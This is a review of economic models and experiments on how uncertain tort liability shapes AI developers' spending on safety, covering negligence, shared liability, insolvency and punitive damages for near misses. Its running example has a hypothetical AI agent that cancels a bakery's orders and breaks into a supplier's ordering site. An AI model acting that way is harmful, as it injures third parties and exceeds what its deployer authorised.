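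The example changes the expected level of liability as well as its predictability. A developer that spends 9 owes nothing if it knows that 9 is enough. When the standard is uncertain, it expects to pay $5 million for the same conduct if every claim succeeds. Some of the extra care in the top row is a response to this higher expected liability.

The direction of the effect also doesn't depend on courts being too strict or too lenient on average, since the possible standards in the example centre on the best level of care. Calfee and Craswell show that even such balanced errors can lead firms to take too much or too little care. They find that too little care is most likely when the best precautions remove nearly all of the risk, because little expected harm is then left for the firm to avoid paying for.

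Suppose instead that each extra million dollars removed 63 per cent of the remaining risk. The best level of spending would be about $4.6 million, leaving only $1 million of expected harm. If the standard might lie up to $2 million above or below that level, the developer would spend about $4.4 million, slightly too little, even if every claim succeeded. In *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, Pelled likewise finds that uncertainty produces excessive care when precautions are less effective. The excess grows if courts treat the accident as evidence of carelessness.

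The model also complicates Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape liability, which is to raise damages in proportion. With the wide range and half of claims failing, doubling damages would raise the developer's level of care from 7.7 to 11.2, while increasing them by a third would bring it to exactly 9. Calfee and Craswell conclude that the right multiplier is smaller than the usual formula implies, and can even be less than one, because the fear of being found careless already provides part of the incentive.

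In *Legal Error*, a survey of this literature, Schwartz (1998) concludes that too much care is the more likely result unless courts' views vary greatly. He adds that because lawsuits are expensive, a firm that takes more care can also discourage people from suing. In the example, q would then fall as x rose, which gives the firm another reason to take extra care.

But Schwartz also describes models in which the firm can only comply or not comply, and in these models errors always weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose courts wrongly hold 20 per cent of compliant firms liable and excuse 30 per cent of non-compliant ones. Complying then lowers the chance of liability from 70 to 20 per cent, rather than from 100 per cent to zero as it would without errors. A developer can vary how much it spends on testing, but its decision whether to release a model is closer to this yes-or-no choice.

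### Paying only for harm that carelessness caused

The models so far assume that a careless developer pays for every accident, including those that proper care would not have prevented. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, rejected that assumption, as did the law professor Mark Grady. Kahan's example, as Schwartz retells it, is a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but courts mistakenly require eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence is liable only for harm from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since higher ones would have cleared the required fence too. Because ten feet is the best height, the extra foot would cost more than the harm it would prevent, so the owner builds ten feet and pays for the occasional injury.

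Under this rule, liability does not jump at the standard, so the second term in the equation disappears and uncertainty can only reduce care. If every claim succeeds, the developer in the example spends about 7.9 with the narrow range and 7.2 with the wide one. If half succeed, it spends only 6.1 even when it knows the standard exactly, and 5.5 with the wide range. Most of the shortfall in the last case comes from low liability, so clarifying the standard would do little to correct it.

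In *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, Hylton (2015) distinguishes how precautions look before an accident from how they look to a court afterwards, and finds that a negligence rule with a causation requirement can produce either too much care or too little.

Schwartz finds Kahan and Grady persuasive in principle but suspects that courts apply their rule only where they can tell what proper care would have prevented. Where they can't, they often ignore the question and make the careless party pay for all the harm. Courts can easily tell what a proper fence would have prevented, but with an AI agent they would have to decide whether a more thoroughly tested model would still have broken into the ordering site.

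That difficulty could affect developers in two opposite ways. If courts skip the question, a careless developer pays for the whole loss, which restores the incentive to take extra care. If courts require the injured party to answer it, many claims will fail, which amounts to a lower q. The traditional burden of proof favours the second outcome, though a court that has already found a developer careless may be reluctant to let it escape liability.

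### Dislike of risk and of unknown odds

The developer in the example cares only about average costs. If it also dislikes risk, it will pay extra to reduce the chance of a large bill, and Calfee and Craswell show that this strengthens the tendency to take too much care when a careless firm pays for all the harm. Economists usually assume that large companies are neutral towards risk because, as Raskolnikov (2017) notes in *Probabilistic Compliance*, shareholders can spread their money over many investments. Managers cannot spread their careers this way, and Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo (2017), in *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, find that managers who dislike uncertainty spend too much on precaution in their model.

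Economists call a risk ambiguous when nobody knows the odds. Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, finds that ambiguity leads a pessimistic injurer to take more care and an optimistic one to take less. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extend the analysis to accidents that the victim can also help to prevent. In both models, the decision-maker takes a weighted average of the best outcome, the worst outcome and the average outcome under its own estimate of the odds.

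Suppose a developer puts the probability of an accident at 1 per cent but gives that estimate only 80 per cent of the weight. If the remaining 20 per cent goes to the worst case, the developer acts as though the probability were about 21 per cent, and if it goes to the best case, 0.8 per cent. Limiting the damage an accident can do is therefore worth 26 times as much to a developer that gives the remaining weight to the worst case as to one that gives it to the best case.

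By the same arithmetic, both developers undervalue a precaution that makes the accident rarer without making it less severe or ruling it out. Such a precaution changes only the estimate, which both developers discount by a fifth.

Experiments find that most people avoid unknown odds, but Chakravarty and Kelsey note that preferring them is the most common attitude when people face losses and very unlikely events. A serious accident with an AI agent is both a loss and very unlikely, so developers may tend to be optimistic about the risk. Chakravarty and Kelsey also find that negligence works better than strict liability when firms are optimistic, because even a fairly optimistic firm will meet a stated standard to avoid the jump in liability from falling below it. This result assumes that the firm knows the standard and is unsure only about the accident. If the standard is also vague, liability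 rises more gradually, which weakens the protection against optimism.

A developer that dislikes unknown odds may not take more care. *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (Franzoni, 2015) models an injurer that bears one cost because it might have to pay damages and another because credible estimates of the accident's probability differ. Taking more care reduces the second cost only if it brings those estimates closer together.

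Suppose everyone agrees that an established containment method leaves a 3 per cent chance of an accident, while half the experts think a new alignment method would leave 0.5 per cent and half think 4.5 per cent. The new method is better on average, at 2.5 per cent, but a developer that dislikes ambiguity might still choose the old one. Franzoni (2017), in *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty*, applies the same reasoning to courts. If the people at risk dislike uncertainty, courts should require more care under negligence only where the safest measures are also the most reliable.

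### When uncertainty is harmless or even useful

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov examine how uncertainty affects a firm's profits rather than its level of precaution. A risk-neutral firm doesn't mind uncertainty about whether anyone will detect a violation, or about the size of the penalty, if the averages stay the same. This matches the earlier comparison between paying a third of the damages for certain and having a one-in-three chance of paying them all.

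Uncertainty about what the law requires harms the firm if enforcers concentrate on the worst violations or if penalties rise with the size of the violation. A vaguer standard makes the firm more likely to turn out to have missed it or exceeded it by a wide margin, but the firm gets no reward for exceeding it. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why sophisticated companies sometimes accept stricter rules in exchange for clearer ones.

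Without those features of enforcement, uncertainty about the standard could raise or lower profits. In the worked example, moving from a known standard to the widest range raises the developer's total cost from $9 million to $13.5 million if every claim succeeds, but lowers it slightly, to $8.7 million, if a quarter succeed. A developer that expects to escape most claims may therefore have little interest in a clearer standard.

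The firm gains from vague law when it needs advance permission from a cautious regulator who approves only plans that clearly exceed the requirements. A vaguer standard raises the chance that the regulator will interpret the law leniently enough to approve the plan. If the regulator interprets it strictly, the firm gets the same refusal whether its plan falls short by a little or a lot.

Raskolnikov finds in simulations that greater legal certainty generally leads to more compliance. This is compatible with the top row of the table, where uncertainty makes the developer spend more, because he measures compliance by the chance that the authorities will find a firm's conduct lawful. A developer that spends 9 against a known standard of 9 is sure to comply. One that spends 11.2 when the standard could be anything from 4 to 14 takes more care but has only a 72 per cent chance of complying.

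He also expects compliance with a vague rule to decline over time if the government does nothing. Clients press their lawyers to approve slightly cheaper precautions, and lawyers gradually settle on a lenient reading of the rule. The same could happen to AI developers' lawyers in the years before courts rule on many cases.

A vague standard can also lead firms to act on information that only they have. Precaution costs some firms more than others, but courts set one standard for the average firm. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue that when the standard is known, firms with very different costs all do exactly what it requires. When it is uncertain, firms with lower costs take more precautions than firms with higher costs, which is closer to what would be best.

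In the worked example, suppose one developer can achieve any given level of safety at half the usual cost, and another at double the cost. The ideal levels are about 13.1 for the first and 6.1 for the second. With a known standard of 9, both choose 9. With the widest range, and if every claim succeeds, they choose 14 and 7.7, which are both closer to the ideal.

Firms may also judge what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that a firm that can take precautions cheaply will rationally infer that others can too, and so expect courts to demand more. A developer with a large safety team and good testing tools might hold itself to a higher standard than a small rival would.

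In *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, Lang (2016) makes a related argument about whether firms take an action at all. EU competition law generally exempts certain restrictive agreements between companies from a ban if the companies' market shares are below 30 per cent, but firms cannot be sure how regulators will measure those shares. A firm at 25 per cent therefore risks a fine and will go ahead only if the agreement is worth enough to it. A firm at 35 per cent might escape a fine, so it too will go ahead if the agreement is worth enough. Lang shows that both effects of the uncertainty benefit society if the threshold is well chosen.

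These arguments imply that uncertainty can direct precaution to where it does the most good, but not that it increases total precaution. In Lang's model, uncertainty encourages the activity most profitable to the firm. For an AI developer, that could be releasing a powerful model, which regulators would otherwise have deterred.

### Which assumptions fit a frontier developer

No settled doctrine covers failures by AI agents, as the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) illustrate. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) is therefore probably closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the middle one. But the economic model assumes that the firm knows how likely each standard is, and Schwartz found no good evidence on how often courts err, even for ordinary accidents.

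The chance that a claim succeeds varies with the kind of harm and depends on identifying whose agent acted, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) also argues. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the user can foresee the exact steps by which an agent will cause harm, which makes the usual test of causation difficult to apply. The paper proposes using the interaction log as the main evidence and judging developers by a standard based on how a reasonable agent would plan. Better logs would raise q, and an agreed standard of this kind would narrow the range.

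The model doesn't account for a developer's influence on q. The developer decides how long to keep its logs and how easily outsiders can trace its agents. If harm is hard to trace, deleting records may reduce expected liability more cheaply than preventing accidents, unless courts hold missing records against the developer, as the EU's new rules allow.

The model also reduces precaution to a single number that the court can observe, but in practice some precautions are easier to show to a jury than others. The extra incentive in the equation's second term applies only to spending that improves a developer's position in court. It is stronger for audits, documented tests and published safety policies than for alignment research that makes a model safer in ways outsiders can't verify. A vague standard could therefore increase a developer's total spending on safety while shifting it towards the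 measures that look most careful.

Developers' attitudes to risk probably don't add much caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats firms as typically risk-neutral and argues that frontier developers in particular are overconfident and racing for market share. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that liability alone is not enough. Still, if he is right about the overconfidence, Teitelbaum's optimistic injurer describes these companies better than the pessimistic one, and unknown odds will make them take less care.

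A developer is most likely to take extra care over harms that are easy to trace and costly if not prevented, such as an injury to a user whose conversations it has stored. It is most likely to take too little care over harms to strangers like the bakery, whose claims are harder to prove and legally weaker. Both predictions assume a single defendant with enough money to pay for the whole accident.

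## Economic models of uncertainty over which party pays

Most accidents involving an AI agent will have several possible defendants, some with little money. A developer then has to guess what share of the damages it will pay and how much care a court will require. Uncertainty about the share affects precaution differently from uncertainty about the standard of care, and in the simplest case has no effect.

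### An uncertain share of the damages

In the worked example, an accident does $100 million of harm and happens with probability 1/(1 + x), where x is the developer's spending on precaution in millions of dollars. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to bear a share s of the damages minimises:

x + s·100/(1 + x)

The developer's cheapest level of investment in safety is 10√s − 1, where s is the share of the loss it bears. That is 9 if it bears the whole loss, about 6.1 if it bears half and 4 if it bears a quarter.

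A developer that cares only about the average outcome also spends 6.1 when it has even odds of paying all of the damages or none. Only its expected share matters, as in the earlier comparison between paying a third of the damages for certain and having a one-in-three chance of paying all of them.

In Calfee and Craswell's model, uncertainty about the standard itself affected precaution because taking more of it improved the developer's chance of owing nothing. Under strict liability with fixed shares, extra testing makes accidents rarer but doesn't change who pays for them. If courts instead divide damages according to fault, extra precaution also lowers the developer's share, which gives it a second reason to spend more. Suppose a developer that spends $6.1 million on precaution would bear half the loss, and each further million lowers its share by five percentage points. It would then spend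 about $8.2 million.

Unclear rules also let companies hold incompatible beliefs about how much each will pay. Shares fixed by law add up to the whole loss, but without them the developer, the software firm and the restaurant group may each expect to pay only a quarter, because each thinks the others are more to blame. None of them then accounts for the remaining quarter of the harm. A large developer may instead overestimate its share, because it is the obvious target for a plaintiff's lawyer.

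Clear immunity reduces precaution more than any of the cases above. With s at zero, precaution saves the developer no money, so the developer spends nothing on it. A statute that replaced an uncertain quarter share with guaranteed immunity would make the law perfectly predictable but cut spending on precaution from $4 million to zero.

### When several parties could prevent the harm

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that when the members of a team share everything they produce and cannot observe one another's effort, no way of dividing the output leads everyone to work as hard as would be best. Each member does all of their own extra work but receives only part of what it adds. Companies that share liability for an accident have the same problem, since each pays for its own precautions but saves only its own share of the damages they prevent.

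Suppose an accident that does $100 million of harm happens only if the developer's precautions and the deployer's both fail, and that its probability is 1/((1 + x)(1 + y)), where x is the developer's spending on precautions and y is the deployer's, in millions of dollars. Ideally, each spends about $3.6 million, which lowers the probability to 4.6 per cent. If they split the damages equally, each spends only $2.7 million and the probability is 7.4 per cent. Giving the developer a larger share would increase its spending but reduce the deployer's. Both would spend the ideal amount if each had to pay the full $100 million, but together they would then pay $200 million, twice the harm done.

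Free riding is worse when one company's precautions can replace another's. If a million dollars reduces the risk by the same amount whichever company spends it, three companies with equal shares will spend a total of only $4.8 million under strict liability, rather than the ideal $9 million.

A clear negligence standard avoids this problem. If courts require each company to spend $3.6 million on safety, and a company must pay for the whole accident when it is the only one that falls short, neither gains by leaving the work to the other. But courts would have to set a standard for every company in the chain, and the companies would have to know it in advance.

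Joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect full damages from any one defendant, changes little if all the defendants can pay and can recover the excess from one another, but it matters when one of them cannot pay its share. If the software firm owes half of the $100 million but has only $10 million, the developer has to pay $90 million. Expecting this, the developer would raise its spending on precaution from $6.1 million to about $8.5 million. The software firm's incentive stays weak because it can lose only $10 million with or without joint and several liability, but the developer gains a reason to ask whether the firms that build on its model carry insurance.

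Another approach places the loss on whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply, known to lawyers and economists as the least-cost avoider. Suppose the developer can remove a flaw for $150,000, while a thousand deployers would each have to spend $2,000 on an approval step to guard against it. The developer should pay, because the deployers' precautions would cost $2 million in total. But if a deployer already has an approval step and switches it off to save time, that deployer is the cheaper avoider. Accidents often involve both a flaw the developer left in the agent and a safeguard the deployer switched off. The rule also gives companies little guidance if a court identifies the cheapest avoider only after the accident and they would have guessed differently.

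### What contracts can and cannot repair

Companies that dislike the law's division of liability can sometimes change it by contract. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whoever the law initially makes liable. Suppose the law makes a restaurant group that uses an AI agent pay for accidents that the agent's developer could prevent more cheaply. The group can offer the developer a higher price in return for a promise to cover those accidents. The contract then also states who will pay, so the companies don't have to guess what a court would decide.

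For an agreement about who pays to work, the companies must be able to observe the precautions that matter or give each other a reason to take them. Whoever promises to pay must have the money, and the law must allow the agreement.

Even a perfect contract between the developer and the restaurant group doesn't protect strangers such as the bakery. The two companies will choose the precautions that minimise their own combined costs. If strangers succeed in only a quarter of their claims, each dollar of harm to strangers costs the two companies 25 cents on average. In the single-developer example, the best contract for the companies would then provide for $4 million of precaution, although $9 million would be best for everyone. The bakery could in principle pay them to be more careful, but before the accident it doesn't know that their agent exists.

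Contracts can also leave people outside them worse off. Two rich companies can reduce what they expect to pay by assigning liability to a third company with few assets, unless the law lets victims sue all three.

### When the damages exceed the company's assets

In 1986, Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. If an accident causes $100 million of harm, a company with $36 million can lose at most $36 million. Suppose that spending x million dollars on precaution reduces the probability of an accident to 1/(1 + x). Under strict liability, the company minimises x + 36/(1 + x) and spends $5 million on precaution, whereas it would spend $9 million if it could pay for the full harm.

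Negligence again works better if the standard is clear. Meeting a known standard of 9 costs this company $9 million, while ignoring the standard would cost it $11 million in precaution and expected damages. The company therefore still complies, and would stop complying only if its assets fell below $25 million.

Limited assets also change the earlier conclusion about an uncertain share. The table shows spending on precaution under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

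| Developer's assets | Certain to owe everything | Certain to owe half | Even odds of owing everything or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 7 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 36 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |

With assets of $64 million, the developer can pay half the damages but not all of them. If it has an even chance of owing everything, it therefore pays $32 million per accident on average, compared with $50 million if it is sure to owe half. Its average legal share is the same in both cases, but uncertainty lowers the amount it expects to pay, so it takes less precaution. Large developers can pay for most accidents on the scale of the bakery's. The lower rows apply to small application builders and to any developer whose model causes a disaster.

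Joint and several liability does little to help cover the harm from a disaster. Gabriel Weil, discussing his article *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, estimates that it increases the largest harm defendants could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) proposes making all the leading AI firms cover any damages beyond what one of them can pay. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from inputs such as its computing power and AI revenue. The post compares this with how the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation assesses banks. A Lawfare article by the same writer presents the proposal partly as a response to slow regulation. For example, a rule for models above a certain size may soon fail to cover smaller models with the same dangerous abilities.

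The scheme would pay victims more and give firms a reason to watch one another. But a firm with $36 million would still lose no more than $36 million in its own accident, so its direct incentive to take care would stay the same. A formula based on computing power and revenue would charge smaller firms less, but it would not lower a firm's charge for testing its models.

In nuclear power, liability is assigned before an accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this precedent to argue that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct money into modelling risks and designing safer systems. He presents them as an aid to regulation, not a replacement for it.

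### A model of an expert who can check the AI's advice

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a choice between making the developer liable and making the user liable. An expert, such as a doctor or an architect, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option earns the expert more, but if conditions turn out bad, it harms a third party and damages the expert's reputation. The expert can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is reliable unless the system hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The expert can also pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some hallucinations.

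Before selling the system, the developer can invest in making it more reliable than the publicly known state of the technology. The expert cannot observe this investment and must infer it from the developer's incentives.

If the expert is liable for harm to the third party, the expert has the right incentives to check the advice and choose between the options. But the developer invests nothing in reliability. It can't charge more for extra reliability that buyers can't see, and it saves nothing by preventing accidents that the expert pays for.

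If the developer is liable, it invests in safety, though less than would be best. But the expert can then use the AI partly to pass liability on to the developer, which usually leads to too little checking and too much risk.

Developer liability can also have the opposite effect on an expert who worries a great deal about reputation. Such an expert knows there will be little reason to check the AI's advice later, and so may not trust the system enough to buy it. For some levels of reliability, an expert who was personally liable would have bought the system, checked its advice and sometimes taken the risky option.

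The expert's checking also weakens the developer's incentive to make the AI more reliable. If the expert catches 80 per cent of hallucinations, a liable developer saves only a fifth as much from each improvement in reliability as it would if nobody checked. Better checking tools can therefore lead to a less reliable AI.

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can produce more total profit than making the developer liable, but only if checking is worthwhile and the technology is moderately reliable. Total profit here also measures social welfare, because they count harm to third parties as a cost. Once the technology is good enough, developer liability is always better. With the values used in one of their graphs, this happens when the AI is reliable about 65 per cent of the time before the developer invests. At that point, a liable developer would raise the AI's reliability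 to about 76 per cent, while a developer with no liability would not improve it.

The model also covers shared liability and a rule that makes the developer liable only if the expert has checked. A larger share for the expert improves checking but discourages the developer from investing, so the best split depends on whether checking or investment matters more. The conditional rule leads to wasteful checking, because the expert checks to escape liability. Under the same rule, if the AI is so reliable that the expert doesn't check, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. If neither party is liable, the expert is careless and the developer invests nothing.

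The model's implications for AI agents are limited because it assumes that both parties can pay for all the harm and that a human decides whether to act on each recommendation. The purchasing manager never saw the agent's plan to cancel the bakery's orders, so he or she had no recommendation to check. The less a deployer can supervise an agent, the less the model supports making the deployer liable. The deployer still chooses the agent's permissions, though, and the model does not cover that decision.

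### A model of the AI supply chain

In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which build it into their products. The businesses could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee with the developer, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell.

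In the main version, accidents cost the businesses money but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer still invests in safety because the businesses will pay more for a safer model, which saves them money. It may invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the gain. The businesses would benefit as a group from paying for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee. A developer that charges a flat subscription invests more than one that charges by usage, because it keeps more of the benefit.

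Competition often has a more favourable effect on the businesses' own safety spending, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. Together they invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The businesses spend less on safety when the developer does more to improve it, but total safety doesn't fall.

In an appendix, Tsoy models a developer that is liable for some of the accident costs. If the law shifts part of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer, investment and profits stay the same, because the developer raises its fees to cover the liability, as Coase's argument would predict. On this model, uncertainty over how courts will divide a fixed total liability between a developer and its customers would matter little, provided that they can adjust their contract accordingly.

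New liability makes safety training more valuable because accidents cost more, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest in it. Safety improves overall if training can prevent most of the accidents that create the new liability. If most of those accidents would happen regardless of training, investment can fall.

De Chiara and colleagues find that a developer with no liability invests nothing in safety, while Tsoy finds that it does invest and that the division of liability hardly matters. The results differ mainly because the businesses buying from the developer in Tsoy's model know how much safety training it has done when they negotiate the fee. De Chiara and colleagues assume that buyers can't tell, and when they drop that assumption, making the user liable also gives the developer the right incentive.

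For AI agents, whether contracts can correct a bad allocation of liability probably depends on the type of failure. A business can test how often an agent misreads an invoice, and pay more for one that rarely does. It is much harder to test whether the agent will break into a supplier's website once in a million tasks. Contracts are therefore least likely to correct a bad allocation for rare and serious failures.

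Neither result applies to harm to third parties who can't collect compensation. Tsoy counts accident costs that fall on the companies, such as fines and lost reputation, and the market price of an AI model doesn't reflect losses that no company in the chain bears. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't disrupt the market enough to drive competitors out.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model the website on which an agent acts, as well as the user and the company that provides the agent. If the website can block agents at will, users and agent companies invest too little, because the website could shut them out after they have invested. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the agent company invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the website and on others.

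Zhang and Xu favour guaranteeing access only to agents that meet verifiable standards of security and accountability. In the flour case, the wholesaler could refuse orders from uncertified agents. The developer would then lose business for skipping safety work, even if the bakery could never win a lawsuit against it. However, certification would have to test for the right behaviour. Zhang and Xu illustrate the benefits with simulations, which don't estimate the effects on any real platform.

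### Making developers pay for near misses

No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no working court to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting part of the damages beforehand. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the incident suggests that something far worse could easily have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that he wants AI companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

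Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer would pay almost none of it. If the model also has a 1 in 5 chance of a near miss, a punitive award of $5 billion after a near miss would make the developer's expected payment $1 billion. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the danger before releasing the model.

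Weil combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that dismissed the risk would still have to persuade an insurer to cover it before training or releasing the model. He still advocated all three in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

American law would have to change a great deal. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to drop that requirement and count such harm, because both would be large changes for judges to make. A statute could also announce the rule before the first accident. The Constitution is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards will be lawful if they are much more than nine times compensation.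 If the near miss in the example did $20 million of damage, the ratio would be 250 to one.

The proposal also depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability will not provide enough incentive to prevent a catastrophe if a dangerous model is likely to give no warning beforehand.

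A developer might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In the example, a filter that stopped nine out of ten near misses would cut the expected punitive damages from $1 billion to $100 million, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil responds that the size of the award should depend heavily on whether measures that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. A court would need good technical evidence to judge that, and he asks AI safety researchers to help provide it.

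The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to estimate. Weil replies that there need not be one correct figure, because juries can use expert testimony to choose an estimate within a reasonable range. But if one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the award in the example could be $5 billion or $50 million. The proposal would therefore raise developers' expected liability while making the amount much harder to predict. A developer that could afford the largest award and cared only about its average payment would still have a stronger incentive to take care.

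Other critics doubt that liability should have such a large role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over, and Weil responds to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld warns that broad strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

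Weil lists problems that even very high liability would not solve. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and government agencies may be immune from lawsuits or indifferent to damages. Liability also gives developers too little reason to do safety research that others can use. If a developer discovers a better alignment method and its rivals copy it, accidents fall across the industry, but the developer saves only the damages it would have paid for its own accidents.

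## Experiments and field studies of precaution under uncertain liability

The models leave open whether an uncertain standard of care makes a firm more or less careful. They also imply that a firm that cares only about averages will ignore uncertainty about enforcement. Economists have tested parts of this in laboratory experiments and in field studies of doctors, device makers and chemical companies. In the most direct laboratory test, uncertainty made people more law-abiding. In a field case from the 1990s, a wave of lawsuits drove companies out of a market even though those companies almost never lost.

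### Uncertain enforcement in the laboratory

The laboratory test framed the decision as whether to speed on a road. The experimenters studied the effects of the expected penalty and, separately, of not knowing which enforcement regime would apply. Participants responded strongly to the expected penalty, and they committed significantly fewer violations when they were unsure of the regime.

The participants apparently disliked the uncertainty itself, as the pessimistic injurers in the ambiguity models do. But a speed limit is a known standard, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond when the standard is uncertain. The participants' situation is closer to that of a developer that knows what care the law requires but not how often injured parties will prove their claims.

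Participants also voted on the regime, and they were much more likely to speed when the one they had voted for took effect. Perhaps they voted for the rules under which they already meant to speed. Either way, the result is a reason to look closely at rules an industry has chosen for itself.

### Liability rules in the laboratory

Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, compared negligence with strict liability in accidents that only the injurer could prevent. Negligence worked better, according to the Grantome database's summary of a grant for their follow-up research. This fits the prediction that a negligence standard gives people a strong reason to comply, at least when they know what the standard is.

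*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) studied a firm that could invest in safety to reduce the chance of an accident that would harm third parties. The firm could not always afford to compensate them, and the authorities could not see how much it had invested. In the 2012 version by Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more investment than no liability did. However, compared with the theory's predictions, liability made much less difference and participants who owed nothing invested far more.

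If developers behave similarly, they will take some precautions even without the threat of lawsuits, and changes in the law will affect their behavior less than the worked examples in the last two sections suggest. But companies may behave differently. A participant in an experiment gives up a small payment to avoid harming a stranger, while a manager at an AI company may have to delay a release when rivals will not delay theirs.

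The same experiment found that investment did not depend on whether the firm could pay for all the harm, which contradicts the judgment-proof model. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022) found the opposite in an experiment where two firms jointly caused harm and each could invest to reduce it. Firms with too little money to pay their share underinvested. The better of two rules for dividing the damages depended on how solvent the firms were relative to each other. The two experiments' designs differ in too many ways to show why the results conflict. The second experiment looks more like the chain from developer to deployer, where a rich company and a poor one often contribute to the same accident.

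Legal rules may also change how much people care about harming others. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet had participants choose between actions that could benefit them at a stranger's expense. Participants faced no law, strict liability or negligence, and the experimenters enforced each rule either perfectly or too weakly to make compliance profitable. Introducing a liability rule made people give more weight to the uncompensated losses they caused, even when enforcement was weak. The effect seemed stronger under strict liability. A developer's engineers might likewise take harm to strangers more seriously once the law makes the company liable for it, even if few victims collect compensation.

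In another experiment, victims could retaliate, and they did so whenever they went uncompensated. Injurers anticipated this and took more care than necessary under negligence, where a careful injurer pays no compensation, but not under strict liability. An AI company's customers can retaliate by leaving, but a business that has never bought anything from the company, such as a bakery, can't retaliate that way.

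Delegation may weaken people's sense of responsibility. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people cheated more when they could hand a task to an AI system, especially when they only had to give it a broad goal. Nobody in those experiments was liable for harm, so they did not test the effect of unclear law. But they suggest that a purchasing manager who tells an agent to buy flour by Friday may feel less responsible for how it does so than one who phones the wholesaler.

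### Doctors and the standard of care

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) compares the effects of two changes that American states have made to malpractice law. Nearly thirty states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what a negligent doctor can owe. Many states have also switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice, about 14 of them during the study period. The study uses hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and surveys about cancer screening from 1987 to 2008.

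The caps had little effect. After a state adopted one, hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes changed by an estimated 0.8 per cent, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 6.6 per cent. The estimated effects on cancer screening, avoidable hospital admissions and injuries in childbirth were also close to zero.

Caps on malpractice damages provide indirect evidence about vague standards. Malpractice liability mostly depends on whether a doctor did what doctors customarily do. If courts always identified the custom correctly, a doctor who followed it would not be liable, and liability would give doctors no reason to do better. In Frakes and Jena's model, liability improves care only because courts might think the custom is stricter than it is, so doctors do a little extra to be safe. A cap limits the damages a doctor could owe because of such a mistake.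 If fear of these mistakes had been producing much extra care, quality should have fallen noticeably after the caps were introduced.

That is a weak test, however, because insurance already pays nearly all the damages doctors owe, so the caps may have changed their incentives very little. Frakes and Jena cite other research that found harm from caps. Currie and MacLeod found more preventable complications in childbirth after states adopted caps, and a study of Texas found that several kinds of adverse event became more common.

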